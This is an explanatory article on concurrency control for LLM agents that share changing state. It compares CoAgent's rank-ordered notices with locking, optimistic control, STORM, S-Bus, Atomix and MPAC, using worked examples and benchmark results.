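| Serial | 50.2 s | Correct | The agents took turns |
| Uncoordinated | 31.8 s | Wrong | B copied the bad image |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Correct | Deadlock, and B started again |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Correct | B aborted and started again |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct | B changed one setting |

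Under locking, both agents began by reading widely and held shared locks on what they had read. A then needed an exclusive lock on `geo`, which B had read. B needed one to add the canary, which fell within the range of deployments that A had read. The agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds. A detector chose B as the victim, undid its work and released its locks. B then had to wait for A to commit before reading `geo` again. B spent about 21 seconds suspended, and the run took longer than running the agents one after the other.

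Taking locks in a fixed order would not easily prevent this deadlock, because each agent already holds a shared lock on something the other wants to change. The agents would have to take exclusive locks from the start, before they know what they will change.

Under optimistic control, B had read the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs made B's record out of date. B lost about 32 seconds of work. This result may make the method look slower than it is. Lyu and colleagues write that an agent in their setup aborts at the first conflict, but in this run B apparently continued until it tried to commit. If B had aborted when A repaired `geo`, at about 16 seconds, and then taken another 32 seconds, the run would have ended after about 48 seconds.

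Under CoAgent, A's repair of `geo` took effect at 15.7 seconds, and the middleware sent B a notice with the new image. B reread `geo`, concluded that only the canary's image was wrong and changed it with one command. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after A's change. The run used 1.20 times as many tokens as serial execution.

### Why locks and retries cost agents so much

Long thinking times make both waiting and starting again expensive. Agents also read far more than they change. They search whole code repositories or list every service before deciding what to do. Suppose an agent has read a fraction *f* of all objects, and another agent then changes *w* objects chosen at random. The chance that at least one change affects something the first agent has read is

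1 − (1 − *f*)^*w*

With three changes, as in A's repair, the chance of a conflict is 27% if the agent has read a tenth of the objects and 88% if it has read half. If it has listed everything, a conflict is certain.

Many of these conflicts are harmless. If one agent adds a line to a log that another has scanned, the second agent's plan probably doesn't depend on that line. Locks and version checks can't detect whether it does, so they treat the change like any other.

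Optimistic control also assumes that an agent can buffer its changes, but an agent repairing a live cluster has to apply a change to see whether it works. Locking assumes that the system can undo one agent's changes after a deadlock, and a cluster has no general way to do that. Lyu and colleagues gave their locking policy CoAgent's own undo mechanism, so it could do more than ordinary locks in the same setting.

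### Ranks, filtered reads and notices

CoAgent gives each agent a rank at launch. Rank 1 comes first, and the final result should match the agents running in rank order. Four rules work toward this:

- **Filtered reads:** An agent's read returns the value left by agents of its own rank or lower. It leaves out changes by higher-ranked agents.
- **One-way notices:** If an agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, the middleware adds a notice to the higher-ranked agent's conversation before the model's next output. The model decides whether its plan is affected and repairs what it needs to.
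- **Undo:** If a lower-ranked agent's write arrives after a higher-ranked agent's write to the same object, the middleware puts them into rank order.
- **Delay:** An action that no program can reverse, such as sending an email, waits until every lower-ranked agent has committed.

In the server example, A evidently had the lower rank. In rank order, the canary doesn't exist yet when A runs, so A was right to leave it out. B had read the bad image, and that was the only mistake left to repair.

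### Two agents that halve each other's number

Lyu and colleagues show that notices alone would not be enough, using an example with two agents and two numbers, *x* and *y*. Agent A has to set *x* to half of *y*, and agent B has to set *y* to half of *x*. If both numbers start at 16, the result is *x* = 8 and *y* = 4 when A runs first, but *x* = 4 and *y* = 8 when B runs first.

Now suppose the agents run together without ranks, and each gets a notice whenever the other changes a number it has read. Both correct their work after every notice:

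| Round | A reads *y* | A sets *x* to | B reads *x* | B sets *y* to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers keep shrinking and the agents never finish. This is a livelock, and it happens even though every correction is right when the agent makes it.

Now suppose A has rank 1 and B has rank 2. Both again read 16 and write 8. B then gets a notice that *x* is now 8, and sets *y* to 4. A gets no notice about *y* because B has the higher rank, and if A rereads *y*, the middleware still returns 16. The run ends with *x* = 8 and *y* = 4, as if A had gone first.

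The argument extends to any number of agents. No other agent can disturb the agent with rank 1, so it finishes as it would alone. After that, no other agent can disturb the agent with rank 2, and so on up the ranks. Notices therefore can't circulate forever, provided that each agent eventually finishes its own work. The drawback is that agents with higher rank numbers do most of the repairs.

### Undoing a write that arrived too early

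Suppose a setting has the value 3. The rank-1 agent has to double it, and the rank-2 agent has to add 1. In rank order, the result is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. If the rank-2 agent acts first, the value becomes 4, and doubling it would give 8. CoAgent reverses the addition, lets the rank-1 agent double 3 to get 6, and then has the addition redone, which gives 7.

If the higher-ranked agent had set the value to 10 regardless of its previous value, the late doubling would not change the final result, so CoAgent would record the doubling without applying it.

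A write may destroy the information needed to undo it, so each tool that writes has three parts. The first saves that information, the second makes the change, and the third restores the earlier state. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of the database's contents.

Reads sometimes require undoing changes as well. For files, CoAgent can keep old versions and return the one that fits the reader's rank. It can also record the list of running programs after every change. But some queries can run only on the live system, so CoAgent must first reverse all higher-ranked changes to the object. One agent's query can therefore temporarily undo another agent's finished work.

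Lyu and colleagues describe what happens next in two ways. In one passage, the middleware reapplies the reversed writes in rank order. In another, it notifies the agents that made the writes, and they decide whether to try again. The difference matters because the second version depends on the model.

A reversal also can't undo what happened in the meantime. If a service ran the wrong image for ten seconds, users may already have received wrong answers. CoAgent avoids this problem for emails and payments by waiting, but then one stalled low-ranked agent can stop every agent above it from sending anything.

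### Ten workloads with built-in conflicts

Lyu and colleagues tested the policies on ten pairs of tasks. They took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records, and five from AIOpsLab, which uses a live Kubernetes cluster. The original tasks never compete for the same objects, so they wrote a second task for each, designed to conflict with it. Each pair ran ten times under each policy, with the inexpensive model DeepSeek v4 flash. A run counted as correct if its final state satisfied handwritten conditions that are also met when the two tasks run one after the other, in either order.

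| Policy | Correct runs | Speed relative to serial | Tokens relative to serial | Conflicts per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated | 13% | about 1.5 | about 1 | – |
| Two-phase locking | Far more than uncoordinated | 1.04 | Substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic control | Far more than uncoordinated | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 aborts |
| CoAgent | Within 5% of serial | 1.4 | 1.15 | – |

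Locking and optimistic control removed most of the speedup from running two agents in parallel, while CoAgent kept most of it. At 1.4 times the serial speed, CoAgent finished a pair of tasks in about 71% of the serial time, compared with about 67% when nothing coordinated the agents.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong result does. CoAgent saved about 29% of the serial time per run but got about 5% more runs wrong. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 5.7, so taking turns is better if a wrong result wastes more time than about six serial runs take. A bad image that goes unnoticed until it receives live traffic could easily do that.

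The speeds also come from tasks designed to conflict. When agents rarely touch the same objects, locks seldom make them wait and optimistic control seldom causes aborts, so CoAgent would have a smaller advantage.

### What the guarantee depends on

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that CoAgent's runs are serializable in rank order once every agent has finished and no notices are waiting. The proof makes three assumptions:

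- Each agent would succeed if it ran alone, at its place in the order.
- Every action on shared state goes through a registered tool and touches only the objects that the tool declares.
- A model that receives a notice correctly judges whether it matters, and repairs everything that depended on the old value.

The last assumption failed in 5 of 100 runs, in which the model received the notice but misjudged whether it was relevant. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is roughly 2% to 11%, but it may be too narrow because the runs repeat only ten pairs of tasks. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better but didn't test any on these workloads.

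CoAgent's middleware sits in front of every tool, but it enforces only the order of writes and the delivery of notices. The model decides whether to act on a notice, much as it decides whether to follow instructions under prompt-only control. Lyu and colleagues accept this and call their method "advisory".

More agents would mean more chances for a misjudged notice. Five agents form ten pairs. If every pair conflicted as the test pairs did, and each had an independent 5% chance of a misjudged notice, about 40% of runs would contain at least one. All the tests used two agents, so the real rate with five could be higher or lower.

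The assumption about tools is also demanding. CoAgent's agents can't use an ordinary command line, because it can change almost anything without declaring what it changes. Instead, a separate model called the ToolSmith builds tools for them on request. The ToolSmith can explore the system but not change it, and for each tool it writes a list of the objects affected and a way to undo the tool's changes.

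On 71 AIOpsLab tasks with the larger DeepSeek v4 pro, the ToolSmith built 25 tools. The agent using them completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an unrestricted command line. This shows that restricting agents to declared tools needn't reduce what they can do. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the tools, which reminded the agent what to check. But the tasks apparently ran one at a time, so the test doesn't show whether the ToolSmith's declarations were complete enough to catch conflicts between agents.

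Incomplete declarations can do serious damage. *Atomix*, which relies on similar declarations, reports tests in which its developers deliberately made them wrong. When tools declared too few resources, 66 conflicts got through in 200 trials. When tools declared the wrong type of effect, the system failed to hold back 17 of 200 irreversible actions.

### Rejecting the write instead of sending a notice

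A mediator can also refuse an agent's write until the agent has caught up. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, describe STORM, which does this for coding agents that share one folder. STORM records the version of every file an agent reads. If *S* is that record, it accepts a write only if

*v*(recorded) = *v*(current) for every file in *S*

After a rejection, the agent receives the current file, the differences and a list of other files that have changed. It also gets a short reservation on the file, which keeps two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's work. The agent keeps its conversation, so recovering from a rejection takes less work than a full restart. STORM's rule is stricter than CoAgent's because an agent can't write at all while its record is out of date. But after rereading, the agent can still submit the same faulty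 edit.

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python libraries with the working code removed, which agents had to rewrite. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to four coding agents under a manager, the results were:

| Method | Average pass rate per library | Share of all tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| Team told in prompts to keep to its own files | 65.4% | 24.0% |
| Team with separate copies, merged later | 63.8% | 24.6% |
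| STORM without comments | 70.9% | 26.6% |
| STORM | 82.5% | 46.2% |

Agents leave short comments in the code to explain the purpose of each change. Without these comments, STORM's lead over separate copies falls from 18.7 points to 7.1 on the average pass rate, and from 21.6 points to 2.0 on all tests. Much of the gain came from a convention that exists only in the agents' prompts. The version check alone may have helped a little, but the results seem to come from one run per library, so a gap of a few points could be chance.

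With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM also had a lower average pass rate than a single agent, though it passed more tests in total.

These experiments give some idea of how often conflicts arise in ordinary coding, which CoAgent's handmade pairs can't. Although the manager tried to give each agent separate files, 21.7% of first-round tasks overlapped with another agent's files when there were up to four coding agents, and 35.1% did when there were up to eight.

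STORM covers only edits made through its own file editor. Agents can still change files from the command line, and STORM can detect such a change afterward but can't stop it. It also rejects edits to different functions in the same file, even though these edits would often be compatible.

*AgentRoom* (2026) takes the opposite approach and automatically merges simultaneous edits within two seconds. This works for compatible edits, but if one agent writes that a project uses PostgreSQL and another writes that it uses DynamoDB, a merge that keeps both statements would be contradictory.

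### Reads that a mediator misses

STORM and CoAgent both need a record of what an agent has read. *S-Bus* tries to build one without any declarations. Agents fetch and update pieces of shared text over HTTP, and the server logs each fetch. When an agent commits a change to one piece, the server rejects it if any other piece in the agent's log has changed since the agent fetched it. For example, if a database schema changes after an agent reads it to write a migration, the agent has to read the new schema before it can commit the migration.

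A model can reuse something from earlier in its conversation without fetching it again. In one workload, only 26.1% of an agent's references in a step had a matching fetch in that step. Keeping the log for the whole session raises coverage, but the paper's corrected estimate is still below 70%. The proofs about S-Bus apply only to reads the server can observe.

S-Bus also shows that preserving every agent's work isn't always useful. In 600 runs where each agent wrote its own piece, the checks didn't affect whether the final text was coherent. In 180 runs where all the agents wrote to the same piece, the final text contradicted itself every time with the checks on and 85.6% of the time with them off. Without the checks, some agents' contributions were lost, along with the contradictions they introduced.

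### Holding back effects until earlier work is done

*Atomix* groups an agent's reads and writes into a transaction and gives each transaction a place in a fixed order, somewhat like CoAgent's ranks. For each resource *r*, the software tracks a frontier, the point in the order up to which all earlier work on *r* has ended. A transaction *T* with position *e*(*T*) can commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that it has read or changed

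Two agents that use different resources therefore don't wait for each other. If an earlier transaction changes something that *T* has read, *T* aborts and tries again. CoAgent would send a notice and let the model decide what to redo.

Atomix works best for actions that can't be reversed. In one test, 500 emails belonged to transactions that later failed, so none should have gone out. Atomix sent none of them and still sent all 500 emails from valid transactions. A method that compensates for failures afterward sent 400 of the unwanted emails, and one that restores the agent to a saved checkpoint sent 200. Two other methods also sent none of the unwanted emails, but they needed more custom code for each tool.

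Lyu and colleagues point out that Atomix protects one phase of work at a time. After an agent commits one transaction, its conversation may still contain an outdated fact when it starts the next. CoAgent tracks what an agent reads throughout its task, so it can still notify the agent about that fact.

### Agents that work for different owners

All these systems assume that one developer controls the agents. CoAgent's ranks would be awkward for two companies to use, because somebody has to decide whose agent does the repairs. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents with separate owners. Each agent announces what it plans to change before it starts. A coordinator compares the announcements and reports any overlap, and the agents state their positions. If they can't agree, a person or an appointed arbiter decides. If no decision comes in time, the coordinator blocks further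 changes to the disputed resources.

In one demonstration, one engineer's agent planned to fix a security bug, and another engineer's agent planned to reorganize the same files. Both agents independently concluded that the security fix should go first. The second agent then tried to commit a change based on the old files, and the coordinator rejected it until the agent had updated its work.

In MPAC's main benchmark, three agents reviewed related code, and the time fell from 131.76 seconds to 27.38, a factor of 4.8. But in the slower version the agents worked in turn, with 68.65 seconds of waiting and rework. The model calls took the other 63.11 seconds. Compared with the calls alone, MPAC was 2.3 times as fast, which is about what one would expect from running three agents at once. Qian and colleagues ran each version only once and haven't formally verified the protocol, which depends on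 a single coordinator behaving correctly.

### The case for building concurrency control in

In their August 2026 position paper, Yang and colleagues argue that developers should treat concurrency control as a basic part of any system whose agents share changing state. But they don't think developers can simply copy locks or optimistic control from databases, because neither suits agents that think for minutes. CoAgent's results support them on this point.

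The CoAgent paper also answers the objection that better models will make such mechanisms unnecessary. It argues that as the number of agents grows, a conflict becomes almost certain however good the model is. If each pair of agents has a 5% chance of conflict, ten agents form 45 pairs and have a 90% chance of at least one conflict. This argument is right about how often conflicts occur, but how much harm they do still depends on the model. CoAgent works only because its models can usually identify which part of a plan a change has invalidated. A better model would probably make fewer mistakes with the same notices of changes, but without them it might never detect a change.

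The evidence on what developers should build is less settled. Yang and colleagues cite CAID, a system in which coding agents work on separate copies of the files. It scored 63.3%, compared with 57.2% for a single agent and 55.5% for agents in an unprotected shared folder. Liu and colleagues used the same approach as a baseline. In their tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, its average pass rate was slightly below a single agent's, and STORM's shared folder did better than both. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they discuss the trade-offs only qualitatively, and they call for benchmarks that vary how often agents compete for the same resources.
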